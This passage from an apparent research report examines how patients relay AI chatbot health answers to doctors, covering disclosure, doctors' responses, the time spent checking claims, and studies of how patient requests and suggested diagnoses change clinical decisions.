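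In this case the doctor could look into the ear, so the diagnosis did not rest on the patient's word. A psychiatrist often has little else to go on, and could count the model's suggestion twice, once as the model's claim and again as part of the patient's own description. Saying that she consulted a chatbot would only partly prevent this, because the patient may not know which parts of her description she would have given without it.

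The participants were mostly women in their twenties who already used AI a great deal, and the researchers had shown them which models were available. The participants themselves judged that their descriptions had improved, and the researchers did not ask their doctors.

### What the doctor cannot see

If the woman with the headache says she has a migraine but does not mention the chatbot, her doctor cannot see her prompt or the alternatives and doubt in the model's reply, and does not know to ask about them. As far as the doctor knows, the diagnosis could be her own idea, her sister's, or another doctor's opinion from last year, and each of these deserves a different amount of weight.

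Naming the source helps less with a chatbot than with a website. A doctor who knows which web page a patient read can open it and see the same text. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user typed, as the two headache messages in the Oxford study showed, so "ChatGPT said it's a migraine" is incomplete even when true. A printout of the reply is also incomplete without the question, because the doctor cannot tell whether the patient omitted a symptom or asked a leading question. Still, a doctor who knows the claim came from ChatGPT can ask what the patient typed and what else the reply contained.

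The studies of disclosure show that patients leave out that a claim came from a chatbot. They do not measure how much of the chatbot's answer patients also leave out, because none of them recorded both the chatbot conversation and the appointment that followed.

### How doctors respond

*Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients* (Lu and Schulz, 2024) reviewed 22 studies and found two broad ways that doctors respond to patients who bring information from the internet. *Participative* doctors look at the information with the patient, explain their own diagnosis, admit when they do not know the subject and recommend reliable websites. *Defensive* doctors refuse to discuss the information or dismiss it as worthless, and some send the patient to a specialist or suggest an extra charge. One Swiss gynaecologist said he tells such patients to "forget it all and listen to what I'm saying".

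A doctor who goes through the information with the patient can recover some of what is missing about where the claim came from, because he finds out what she read and how she understood it. If he reacts defensively, he may be right that the claim is wrong, but he won't learn what else she read, and she learns not to mention what she has read next time.

Most of this evidence is self-reported by doctors. One of the 22 studies used recordings of 21 consultations between oncologists and breast cancer patients. It found the same participative behaviour that doctors had described in other studies, including admissions of limited knowledge. But doctors may behave better when they know they are being recorded.

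Many doctors use both approaches. Physicians in a Swiss interview study said they became more guarded when a patient seemed to have little understanding of health, showed no respect for their expertise or would not consider their advice. Doctors in Canada and Norway liked patients who searched to learn more about a condition, but found it difficult when patients had already diagnosed themselves. A patient who announces a chatbot's diagnosis therefore risks a worse reception than one who asks a question. This gives patients a reason to rephrase the chatbot's answer as a question and not mention the chatbot. If doctors are more guarded with patients who understand less, the patients who most need a claim explained may be less likely to get an explanation.

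Patients probably overestimate how hostile doctors are to information from the internet or AI. In surveys from South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, about 20% of physicians felt that internet-informed patients challenged or undermined their authority. Zocdoc reports that 77% of healthcare providers feel positive about patients using AI for health, though it sells to both groups and so has some interest in that result. But a patient usually can't tell in advance how a doctor will react, and one bad reaction may keep her quiet with the next doctor.

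Almalki and AlMubarak asked physicians in Saudi Arabia about AI. Of the 393 who replied, 40.5% agreed that AI tools have a positive influence on the physician-patient relationship, 29.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only about a fifth thought that health information from AI was reliable, and 78.4% thought that using it for self-diagnosis posed significant risks. On a score that combined familiarity with AI and opinions of it, physicians under 30 averaged 17.8 and those aged 50 or over averaged 10.2.

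The 262 physicians who had recently met patients who used AI also described what they did:

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| I spend more time when patients present AI information | 79.4% |
| I discuss the AI information with them | 75.6% |
| Patients' use of AI makes my decisions more challenging | 65.7% |
| I consider the AI information when they present it | 55.3% |

More physicians discuss AI information than take it into account, so some of these discussions are presumably attempts to correct the patient. Correcting a patient still counts as engagement, and three quarters is a much better figure than most of the Polish respondents would have expected. But the physicians could report only on information they knew came from AI. They may respond quite differently to an AI claim that they mistake for the patient's own idea.

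### Whose diagnosis the patient believes

Once the doctor has given an opinion, the patient can compare it with what she read. Ruth Milanaik and colleagues tested the effect of this in an online experiment with 1,374 parents. Each parent read about a child who had had a rash and a worsening fever for three days. One group then saw doctored search results that pointed to scarlet fever. Another saw results that pointed to Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and a control group saw none. All of them then read that the doctor had diagnosed scarlet fever. Pediatric Academic Societies' *Internet Health Information Can Reduce Parents’ Trust in Doctors’ Diagnoses* (2017) gives the results:

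| Search results the parent saw | Trusted the doctor's diagnosis | Likely to seek a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet fever, the same as the doctor | 90.5% | 21.4% |
| None | 81.0% | 42.0% |
| Kawasaki disease, a different diagnosis | 61.3% | 64.2% |

*Paging Dr. Google* (2019), the journal version, reports the same pattern, and every difference from the control group was statistically significant. The doctor's diagnosis was identical in all three groups, so changing the search results alone moved trust by 29 percentage points and tripled the share of parents who wanted a second opinion.

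The parents who lost trust were not necessarily making a mistake. Scarlet fever and Kawasaki disease both cause a rash and fever, Kawasaki disease needs prompt treatment, and the doctor in the story gave no reasons for diagnosing scarlet fever. A parent who had just learned of a dangerous alternative had good reason to ask about it.

The effect on parents whose search results agreed with the doctor is almost as worrying. They were half as likely as the control group to want a second opinion, although the results contained nothing about the child that the doctor didn't already know. Suppose the woman with the headache tells her doctor she has a migraine, and the doctor accepts this without asking how the headache began. She will go home believing that a chatbot and a doctor independently reached the same conclusion, and she will be less inclined to question either.

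The experiment used an imaginary child and web results from before chatbots, and parents could not ask the doctor anything. Real doctors examine the child and explain their reasoning, so the effect in a clinic could be smaller. But it could be larger with a chatbot, because a chatbot can keep answering a parent's objections. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI answers.

The lay intermediary therefore also has to decide whether to accept the expert's correction. A doctor who spots the AI's mistake prevents harm only if the patient follows the doctor's advice.

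Some patients do take the correction back to the model. One participant in the study by Cao and colleagues had a doctor who recommended red-light and ozone therapy. A model told her that one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the tissue, so she decided to stop after one and ask for medication if the doctor wanted more. She raised this at a later appointment, and the doctor agreed the plan was workable. Another participant put off surgery that her doctor wanted to schedule that day, so that she could discuss it with the model and her family. In the Polish survey, 49.5% of those who used AI for health said they had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations after using it.

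Other patients side with the doctor. Alemdar and colleagues found that lasting reassurance came mainly from the physician's explanation. One woman had stayed awake until morning after reading a chatbot's answer, and she stopped asking chatbots about illness after her doctor reassured her. Another came to trust the chatbot more because it usually agreed with her doctor, though she still trusted the doctor more. Judging the chatbot against her doctor is reasonable, but agreement on easy questions may lead her to rely on it for a hard one.

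Mistaken claims are harder to correct when people don't mention them. A doctor who does not know that a parent has read about Kawasaki disease has no particular reason to explain why the child does not have it, so the parent leaves with the question unanswered. Milanaik advised paediatricians to encourage parents to share their concerns, and then to explain why they had ruled out other diagnoses. The advice is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether an explanation restores trust.

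### Whether it helps to talk about it

Several studies in Tan and Goonawardene's review link discussion of online information to better appointments. In a US study of 120 rheumatology patients, both patients and physicians were more satisfied when they had discussed information from the internet, even if the patient had not said where it came from. At primary care clinics in Israel, patients who shared their findings felt they received more attention. Of the Saudi outpatients who had discussed their findings, 71.7% thought doing so had improved their relationship with their doctor.

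Other surveys found smaller benefits. In an Italian survey, most patients saw no effect on their relationship with their doctors, while 13.4% thought their searches had helped it and 8.1% thought they had harmed it. In a survey of Australian cancer patients, 24% saw an improvement and 8% saw damage.

Sommerhalder and colleagues found that patients and physicians sometimes clashed over how to interpret what the patient had read, and that some patients valued this information above the physician's expertise. The physician's reaction also matters. In a US survey by Murray and colleagues (2003), about half of the patients who thought their physician felt threatened were seriously dissatisfied with the visit.

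In a survey of Brazilian patients by Arruda and colleagues, 31.5% disagreed that their doctor seemed satisfied when they presented online information, and only 16% agreed. Yet 38.5% felt that presenting it got them a better explanation of their illness, against 16% who did not. Many seem to have put up with an irritated doctor because they learned more. Patients with more schooling were more likely to notice displeasure, while those with less schooling were more likely to feel that they received extra attention and a better explanation.

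It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the discussion itself. Patients often wait to see how a doctor behaves before they mention a search, so those who speak up may already have had a sympathetic doctor. In a Vienna study of people with schizophrenia and related conditions, patients who had a good relationship with their doctor mostly judged the doctor's reaction positive, even when it was evasive or openly critical. The 18 studies relied on surveys, interviews and observation, and none randomly assigned patients to mention or withhold their findings.

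Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether the doctor corrected a wrong claim. A doctor who goes along with a mistaken diagnosis may have a shorter and friendlier appointment than one who argues, and a satisfaction survey would count that appointment as a success.

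## How much work does checking relayed claims create for clinicians?

Many doctors say appointments take longer when patients bring information from the internet or AI. Nobody appears to have timed appointments in which patients bring answers from their own chatbots, so estimates of the extra work rest on doctors' opinions and on timings of related practices.

### What American doctors reported in 2001

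The most detailed survey of doctors is more than twenty years old. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (Murray, Lo and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey sent to 2,000 randomly chosen US physicians between November 2000 and February 2001, of whom 1,050 replied. Of those who replied, 85% had seen a patient bring information from the internet to a visit, though 59% said that fewer than a fifth of their patients had done so. Three quarters thought the growth of online health information was a good thing, even though 84% rated their patients as only fair or poor at judging its quality.

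The researchers asked half the physicians in the sample about the last time a patient had brought information to a visit, because a recent visit is easier to recall than a typical one. The 430 physicians who had such a visit to describe rated the information as at least somewhat relevant in 82% of cases and at least somewhat accurate in 74%. Of the patients, 90% seemed to want the physician's opinion of the information. Some also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral (13%).

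| Effect of the information on | Improved | No difference | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency of the visit | 16% | 45% | 38% |
| Physician-patient relationship | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Quality of care | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Patient's health outcome | 21% | 75% | 4% |

Time was the only one of the four on which more physicians saw harm than benefit. The harm was concentrated in certain visits:

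| What the physician said about the visit | Less time-efficient if yes | Less time-efficient if no |
|---|---|---|
| The patient was challenging my authority | 71% | 32% |
| The request was inappropriate for the patient's health | 61% | 28% |
| The information was inaccurate | 58% | 31% |
| The information was irrelevant | 57% | 34% |
| I did not have enough time to discuss it | 55% | 29% |

These factors overlap, so Murray and colleagues also estimated the effect of each with the others held constant. The odds of lost time were 3.6 times as high when physicians felt challenged, 2.6 times as high when they lacked time to discuss the information, 2.5 times as high when the patient made an inappropriate request, and 1.8 times as high when they saw more than 100 patients a week. Physicians were also more likely to report lost time if they thought the patient was not taking responsibility for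 her health, or if they had trained in the United States rather than overseas. Inaccurate information no longer separately predicted lost time. This may be because a wrong claim takes little time to correct when a patient only asks about it, but much more when she wants a treatment because of it.

Only 17% of physicians felt challenged, but feeling challenged was associated with every kind of harm in the survey. It was the strongest predictor of a worse relationship with patients, ahead of inappropriate requests, and the only independent predictor of worse care. Inaccurate information and feeling challenged were the two predictors of worse health outcomes, with nearly equal effects.

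Physicians did everything the patient wanted in 23% of visits and part of it in 59%. They considered about a third of the requests inappropriate, and of those they met 4% completely, met 59% partly and refused the rest. Murray and colleagues conclude that physicians appear to give in to inappropriate requests, either to protect the relationship or because refusing takes time. Consistent with the second reason, 59% of physicians who refused a request said the visit had become less efficient, compared with 27% of those who met it in full. But nearly every patient wanted an opinion, so a physician who gave one and declined to order the test may have counted that as partly meeting the request. The 4% of inappropriate requests that physicians met completely amount to about five visits.

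All of these figures come from recollections and opinions. The same physician judged whether the information was accurate, whether the request was appropriate and whether the visit had suffered, so a physician who remembered an irritating visit may have marked it down on every question. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective data on whether requests were inappropriate or on quality of care. The answer "less time-efficient" also doesn't measure the minutes lost, so a doctor who lost two minutes would have ticked the same box as one who lost twenty.

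### Where doctors think the time goes

Some of the work happens outside the appointment. *Are Physicians Ready for Patients With Internet-Based Health Information?* (Ahmad, Hudak and colleagues, 2006) reports on focus groups held in 2002, in which 48 family physicians in Toronto discussed patients who bring information from the internet. One described patients who arrived with a package of 60 sheets. Another asked patients to leave the material for a couple of weeks and read it after they had gone, which kept the appointment short but still took the doctor's time. A third let patients "slug it out with the specialist" if the material was too specialized, which left the checking to another doctor. Several objected that nobody paid them for this work.

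These physicians could think of only a few cases in which a patient's research had saved time, though such research had occasionally helped with a diagnosis or a referral. One woman had vertigo after leaving a ship, and neither her family doctor nor an ear, nose and throat specialist could explain it. She found the diagnosis online, along with a physician in Ontario her doctor could refer her to.

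Searching online can also change how often patients visit and what they ask for. For *Online enquiries and health concerns*, Wangler and Jansky (2023) surveyed 2,532 German general practitioners. Of the doctors, 72% said that patients who search online ask more questions, 38% said these patients visit more often, and 83% had noticed that patients badly frightened by a search tend to demand further tests. Only a quarter of the invited doctors responded, and those who found the subject annoying may have been more likely to do so.

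*The effect of Dr Google on doctor–patient encounters in primary care* (Van Riel, Auwerx and colleagues, 2017), a study in Flanders, found that 26% of people who looked up health information said they were usually or always more likely to see their doctor than they had intended. Another 14% said they usually or always dropped a planned visit. The survey did not count visits, so it cannot show whether the total rose. Eight of the nine doctors interviewed for the study said patients' searches had positive effects on the consultation.

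For AI, the closest counterpart to the American survey is the Saudi one by Almalki and AlMubarak, in which 79.4% of physicians who had met patients presenting AI information said they spent more time with them. This is about twice Murray's 38%, but the questions differed. The Saudi physicians said whether they agreed that they spend more time with such patients, so a physician who saved time could only disagree. Murray's physicians could say that a particular visit had become more efficient.

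### What happens when researchers time the work

Doctors' sense of their workload can differ from the time they actually spend. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilot projects where AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' messages, many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent. Doctors could similarly overestimate or underestimate the time they spend checking AI claims that patients bring them.

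The closest timed evidence comes from a randomized trial at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients either to answer a chatbot's questions before seeing a specialist or to go straight in. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report the chatbot wrote for them, 11 seconds more than they spent on the control group's report, which gave only age and sex. The net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while comparable colleagues outside it saw 24.8.

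This is good evidence that an organized history can save time, but it doesn't show what happens when a patient relays a chatbot's answer, because the report went straight to the doctor and the hospitals had helped design the chatbot that wrote it. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out that the report also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the saving may not come from the history alone. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so the total time per case rose even though doctors spent less.

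A smaller trial, *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, found a similar saving when a chatbot explained a CT scan to patients before the doctor did. Among its 86 patients, the doctor's talk took a median of 120 seconds after the chatbot and 195 seconds without it. The doctors were better than the chatbot at easing patients' worries.

Other kinds of preparation are associated with longer visits. *Concerns raised by people treated for head and neck cancer* analysed recordings of 65 follow-up appointments, which averaged 618 seconds when patients had used a checklist of concerns and 426 seconds when they hadn't. Patients with a checklist also raised about twice as many concerns (5.1 against 2.6), including 28 psychological ones in total, against 3 in the other group, so their doctors heard about problems that might otherwise have gone unmentioned.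 *Implementation and Evaluation of a Social Networking Service–Based Mobile Patient-Generated Health Data* found somewhat longer visits (a median of 292 seconds against 250) for patients who sent in their own health data beforehand. Timings were missing for 28% of these patients and 58% of those who sent nothing, so the difference may mean little.

These results are compatible. Visits got shorter with the two chatbots, which did work the doctor would otherwise have done, such as taking a history or explaining a scan, and longer with the checklist, which gave patients more to discuss. A patient who brings a chatbot's diagnosis along with a clear account of her symptoms may save the doctor some work and also add more to discuss, but no study seems to have timed such visits. Tan and colleagues tested a chatbot that prepares patients for appointments but did not time the appointments. *Layperson-Friendly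 AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes plans to time consultations in two randomized trials that give patients AI-simplified versions of their medical documents.

There is even less evidence on messages. Clinicians handle up to 20 patient messages a day and spend 50 minutes a day in their inbox, 37% of it outside working hours, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. But *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that message volume jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since, so much of the load predates the widespread use of chatbots. None of these studies separates messages that relay an AI claim from the rest. Nobody seems to have counted the extra tests and referrals that such claims lead to, either, although many patients say they have asked for them.

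### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

In 2001, patients had to find a web page, read it and print it. Now they can type a question and get an answer about their own case in seconds, and each further answer takes almost no extra effort. But checking an answer still takes the time of someone with medical training. Software maintainers, courts and research journals face the same imbalance.

Chatbot answers also tend to be long. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared replies to real questions about medicines and found a median of 186 words from the chatbot and 77 from physicians. This is probably the least important difference, because 186 words take about a minute to read, and the doctors in Toronto were getting far longer printouts in 2002.

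A more important factor is that chatbot answers are personal. A doctor who has read a popular web article about statins can give the same correction to every patient who brings it in. A chatbot writes a new answer for each patient, so a correction that suits one may not suit the next. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, reports a KFF poll in which 41% of people who had asked a chatbot about health had uploaded test results or clinical notes. A doctor may have to open the same records to check the chatbot's interpretation.

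Most claims will not take long to check. The doctor whose patient thinks she has a migraine needs a few seconds to ask how fast the headache came on. But a claim that the doctor has to look up can take longer than the whole appointment. *The application of foraging theory to the information searching behaviour*, a 2011 study, found that general practitioners spent an average of 17.7 minutes on a complete search for information and 30.3 minutes when the search failed. Doctors can now search much faster with their own AI tools, but they then have another AI answer to check.

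Correcting a claim may not end the clinician's work, because the patient can take the correction back to the chatbot and return with a reply. One patient in Cao and colleagues' diary study said she had learned from a model how to guide the doctor into giving a more definite response. This may well have improved her care, but it would also have taken more of the doctor's time.

AI could also reduce the time doctors spend checking claims. In Murray's survey, accurate and relevant information was much less likely to take extra time, and a good chatbot's answer about the patient's own case may be more accurate and relevant than a web page found by searching. How much time this saves depends on how many claims patients bring. If models become half as likely to be wrong and patients bring twice as many claims, doctors will have the same number of mistakes to correct and more correct claims to check,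 because they can't tell which claims are correct without checking them.

### A day with 20 appointments

Suppose a clinician has 20 appointments of 15 minutes each, or 300 minutes of work. Fifteen minutes is at the short end of the usual range in US primary care, and appointments in Britain and Japan often last ten minutes or less. Suppose also that three of her patients (15%) bring a claim that takes five extra minutes to check. The 15% and the five minutes are assumptions, since nobody has measured either.

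If three patients each bring a claim that takes five minutes to check, a clinician loses 15 minutes, the length of one appointment. With six such patients, she loses two appointments. If one of the three claims instead needs a full search of 17.7 minutes, she loses nearly 28 minutes, most of it on a single patient.

Suppose some of the other patients arrive with an organized history. In the Chinese trial, this saved about a minute per patient, so 15 such patients would offset three five-minute checks. The saving could be larger in a 15-minute appointment than in one of under five minutes, because there is more history-taking to shorten. If each prepared patient saved three minutes, five would be enough. Nobody has yet collected the data needed to tell whether AI lengthens or shortens this clinician's day.

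Any time saved may also be used for other things in the appointment. In *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, some patients who filled in a form before seeing their doctor thought the appointment was no shorter but made better use of the time. That benefits them, but it leaves the doctor no extra time to check claims.

### Why a few extra minutes can cause long delays

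Fifteen minutes is only 5% of this clinician's day, which sounds manageable. The effect on her patients depends on how much slack she has. A simple formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why:

average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

*Arrivals* is the average number of patients who ask to be seen each day, and *capacity* is the average number the clinician could see each day if someone were always waiting. *Time in system* runs from the patient's request to the end of the appointment.

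Suppose the clinician has 330 minutes a day for appointments. At 15 minutes each she could see 22 patients, and 20 ask to be seen. The average time in the system is 1/(22 − 20), or half a working day. Each claim that needs checking makes her average appointment longer and so reduces her capacity:

| Patients a day who need five extra minutes | Average appointment | Capacity per day | Average time in system |
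|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 22.0 | 0.5 days |
| 1 | 15.25 minutes | 21.6 | 0.6 days |
| 3 | 15.75 minutes | 21.0 | 1.1 days |
| 5 | 16.25 minutes | 20.3 | 3.3 days |
| 6 | 16.5 minutes | 20.0 | Grows without limit |

The first three checks add about half a day to patients' average time in the system, and the next two add more than two days. With six, she can see exactly as many patients as arrive, so she has no spare capacity to recover from a busy day and the queue keeps growing. For a clinician who could see 30 patients a day, the same six claims would raise the average time only from 0.10 to about 0.14 days.

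The formula assumes that patients arrive at random, that appointment lengths vary widely, and that nobody gives up and goes elsewhere. It also gives a long-run average, which a clinic close to full capacity might take months to reach. Booked appointments of similar length produce shorter waits than the formula predicts, so it fits a walk-in clinic or an inbox of messages better. But waits also rise steeply near full capacity under less extreme assumptions.

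A clinician probably won't let the queue keep growing. She can work late, turn patients away or spend less time on each check. If the number of claims rises from three a day to six and she wants to keep the average wait at about one day, she has to cut each check from five minutes to two and a half, because she still has only 15 minutes a day for all of them.

Halving the time would barely affect checks that need only one question, but it could spoil a check that requires old test results. A rushed doctor may approve a wrong claim (a *false acceptance*) or turn down a right one (a *false rejection*). Murray's survey figures don't suggest that physicians short of time simply gave in. They fully met the patient's request in 13% of visits, against 29% for physicians who had enough time. They partly met it more often, and refused about equally often (19% against 17%). It is unknown how many of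 these decisions were mistakes, because nobody independently checked which requests were right.

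## Does a relayed claim change the expert's judgment, for better or worse?

Patients' requests do change what doctors decide, and the best evidence comes from actors who visited doctors unannounced. In 2003 and 2004, Kravitz and colleagues sent *standardized patients*, actors trained to present the same case to different clinicians, on 298 visits to 152 primary care physicians in California and New York State. Some actors described major depression. Others described adjustment disorder, a spell of low mood after a stressful event, for which the case for medication is usually weaker. In about a third of visits the actor asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, in a third for medication in general, and in the rest for nothing. *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005) gives the share of visits in which the physician prescribed an antidepressant:

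| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| A named brand | 53% | 55% |

Both kinds of request increased prescribing for both conditions. But the general request raised it more when the actor described major depression (45 percentage points, against 29 for adjustment disorder), and the brand request raised it more when the actor described adjustment disorder (45 points, against 22 for major depression).

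### Willingness to act and the ability to tell cases apart

A request can make a doctor more willing to act, and it can also change how well she identifies the patients who need action. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions made from uncertain evidence, measures these effects separately. In the simplest version, each case gives the doctor an impression of some strength. Impressions are stronger on average for cases that call for treatment than for cases that don't, but the strengths for the two kinds of case follow overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. A doctor with a d′ of zero can't tell the two kinds of case apart. The *threshold* is how strong an impression she needs before she acts.

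Both can be worked out from two rates. The hit rate is how often she treats cases that call for treatment, and the false alarm rate is how often she treats cases that don't:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A threshold of zero lies halfway between the two averages, and a negative threshold means she acts on weaker evidence than that.

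Suppose we count major depression as the case for prescribing. When the actor asked for nothing, the hit rate was 31% and the false alarm rate 10%, so d′ is −0.50 − (−1.28), or about 0.8. The same sum for the other visits gives:

| What the actor asked for | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medication in general | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A named brand | 0.0 | −0.1 |

This calculation is an illustration, not a result of the trial. It also applies a strict standard to the doctors. It counts prescribing an antidepressant for adjustment disorder as a mistake, though it isn't always one, and it counts a doctor who refers a depressed patient to a therapist instead of prescribing as having missed the case.

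Both requests lowered the threshold by about the same amount. Doctors could tell the two conditions apart about as well after a general request as after no request, but after a brand request they prescribed about as often for one condition as for the other. Each percentage comes from only about 50 visits, so the difference between 0.8 for no request and 1.0 for a general request could easily be chance. The fall to zero after a brand request is harder to attribute to chance, since zero is roughly two standard errors below the first figure and nearly three below the second.

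The trial did not test why the brand request had this effect. Perhaps a doctor who is asked whether medication might help has to work out how depressed the patient is, while a doctor who is asked for a specific drug can answer the easier question of whether there is any reason to refuse it. If so, the problem is the same as with the patient who opens with "I need lithium", who doesn't state the diagnosis behind the request, and the doctor may not check it.

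*Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache* reports a similar result in a small study of pharmacists. Simulated patients with essentially the same headache visited 17 pharmacies, where some described their symptoms and others asked for a product. The researchers scored the pharmacists' advice 2.17 out of 4 when patients described symptoms and 1.64 when they asked for a product, though the conversations did not differ significantly in length. Neither score is good, but the pharmacists gave better advice to people who had not already decided what they wanted.

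### Requests that doctors have reason to refuse

A request for a particular drug or test makes doctors more likely to provide it, even when they may have good reasons to refuse. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) tested this with drugs that had known drawbacks. In one scenario, physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica. In half of the videos, the patient ended with a general request for help with the pain. In the other half, the patient described taking one of a spouse's leftover oxycodone tablets the night before and being amazed at how well it worked (this wording comes from *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, which analyses the same videos).

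Although the patient only hinted at wanting oxycodone, physicians were more likely to prescribe a strong narcotic and less likely to prescribe a weak one. In a second scenario, patients who asked for Celebrex, a brand of anti-inflammatory, were much less likely to get an older, nonselective anti-inflammatory. McKinlay and colleagues also varied the patient's race, sex and social class, and recruited male and female physicians with different amounts of experience, but none of these factors affected whether physicians went along with the request.

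A patient who says that a drug worked gives the doctor some evidence, even if it is weak. Roczniewska and colleagues avoided this complication in *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision* (2025). They asked 593 primary care physicians in Sweden to read six short cases each and rate, from 0% to 100%, how likely they were to provide a practice that recent guidelines advised against. They randomly varied other details of the cases, including whether the patient strongly requested the practice.

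The average answer was 27%. A request added 14 percentage points, slightly more than the physician's own good opinion of the practice (13 points) and about twice as much as convincing evidence against it took away (7 points). The effect of a request depended heavily on the other details:

| Situation | Points added by a request |
|---|---|
| The practice takes little of the physician's time | 29 |
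| The practice takes a lot of the physician's time | No effect |
| The practice costs the clinic little | 18 |
| The evidence against the practice is unconvincing | 19 |
| The evidence against the practice is convincing | 12 |

These patients offered no new information, so their requests can only have lowered the physicians' threshold. The same is probably true of an experiment described in CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing*. In one version of the case, a mother asked for antibiotics for her daughter's ear infection so that the girl could compete at a swimming meet that might decide a scholarship. That reason has no bearing on whether the infection is bacterial.

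The Swedish physicians were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary cases, and some had volunteered through Facebook groups, so the exact numbers may not apply in a clinic. But the pattern is plausible. A request matters most when saying yes is quick and easy, as it often is with a blood test or a repeat prescription. Good evidence against the practice weakened the effect of a request by about a third, which suggests that requests can influence even well-informed doctors.

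Doctors' accounts differ on how often they give in to patients. *When do doctors follow patients' orders?* (2014) concludes from physicians' reports that patients rarely influence them, least of all in large workplaces. In *Physician Response to Patient Request for Unnecessary Care*, many primary care physicians admitted to agreeing to such requests. The physicians whom Murray and colleagues surveyed said they had met most requests at least in part. The experiments deserve more weight than these surveys, because a doctor can't easily tell what she would have done if the patient had said nothing. She may not even notice that the patient wanted something. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review, reports that patients more often influence treatment in subtle ways, such as how they describe the problem, and that clinicians are more likely to miss these than an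 outright request.

### When the patient is right

Kravitz and colleagues also found that requests prevented serious omissions. They counted a physician's first response to major depression as minimally acceptable if it included an antidepressant, a referral to mental health care or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Among the actors who described major depression, 56% of those who asked for nothing got at least one of these, compared with 90% of those who asked for a specific brand and 98% of those who asked for medication in general.

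By this measure, physicians failed 44% of the depressed patients who made no request and almost none of those who asked about medication. Requests for a specific brand also helped a great deal, but they left doctors unable to tell the two conditions apart when prescribing. Leaving major depression untreated is usually a worse mistake than giving an antidepressant to someone who may not need it, so the requests may well have done more good than harm. The trial used roughly equal numbers of patients with each condition, but in real clinics the balance would also depend on how many people with each condition ask for drugs.

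Patients can also talk doctors out of unnecessary treatment. In *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang sent pairs of simulated patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same physicians in China. One of each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and the other only described the symptoms. The patients who asked got fewer antibiotics, spent less on drugs and heard more about side effects, but the quality of their interactions with the physicians was worse.

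This study and the antidepressant trial give the best evidence that a patient's contribution can correct an expert. The actors who did best asked about medication in general, and the Chinese patients asked a question, so neither group stated a conclusion. The studies didn't compare a question with a claim that had the same content, so they don't show that questions always work better than claims. But a patient can nearly always turn a chatbot's answer into a question, and these results give some reason to do so.

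Researchers have recorded few cases in which a patient used AI to correct a diagnosis. The clearest is in the diary study by Cao and colleagues, where a woman suspected she had an ear infection and her doctor confirmed it after looking again. He might have found it anyway, but she gave him a specific reason for a second look. Cases like hers show that a relayed claim can correct an expert, but not how often this happens, because patients are more likely to report that a chatbot caught a doctor's mistake than that a doctor corrected the chatbot.

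### What a suggested diagnosis does to a doctor's reasoning

Requests concern treatment, but many relayed claims are diagnoses. Psychologists have studied for years how a suggested diagnosis affects doctors. In their experiments, the suggestions came from other doctors, software or the researchers, never from patients. Most participants were trainees working from written cases.

The most worrying results come from *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012). In the study, 38 trainee specialists in the Netherlands read eight cases based on real patients, each with a suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. They accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The article says they accepted 52% of the wrong ones, though the scores it reports for those cases work out at about 41%.

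The trainees seem to have known enough to do better. In a pilot, 15 similar doctors had the same 75 seconds per case but no suggestions. They correctly diagnosed about 82% of the cases later shown with a wrong suggestion and 70% of those later shown with a correct one. Going by the reported scores, correct suggestions may have raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while wrong ones lowered it by at least 23. If those effects held generally, suggestions would have to be right about 70% of the time for doctors to benefit from hearing them. The conditions that users named in the Oxford study were right 38.7% of the time.

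That comparison is rough. The pilot was tiny, the two groups had different tasks, and the researchers chose incorrect diagnoses that were plausible enough to fool people. But it does show why the accuracy of relayed claims matters so much. Going along with suggestions can help or do harm, depending on how many of them are right.

Trainees also did not detectably adjust their trust to the source's record. Half of them saw four correct suggestions before four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected early correct suggestions to make people more trusting and early wrong ones to make them more critical, but the order made no significant difference. Four cases may be too few to build trust or distrust, and a doctor who has known a patient for years has much more evidence of how reliable that patient is.

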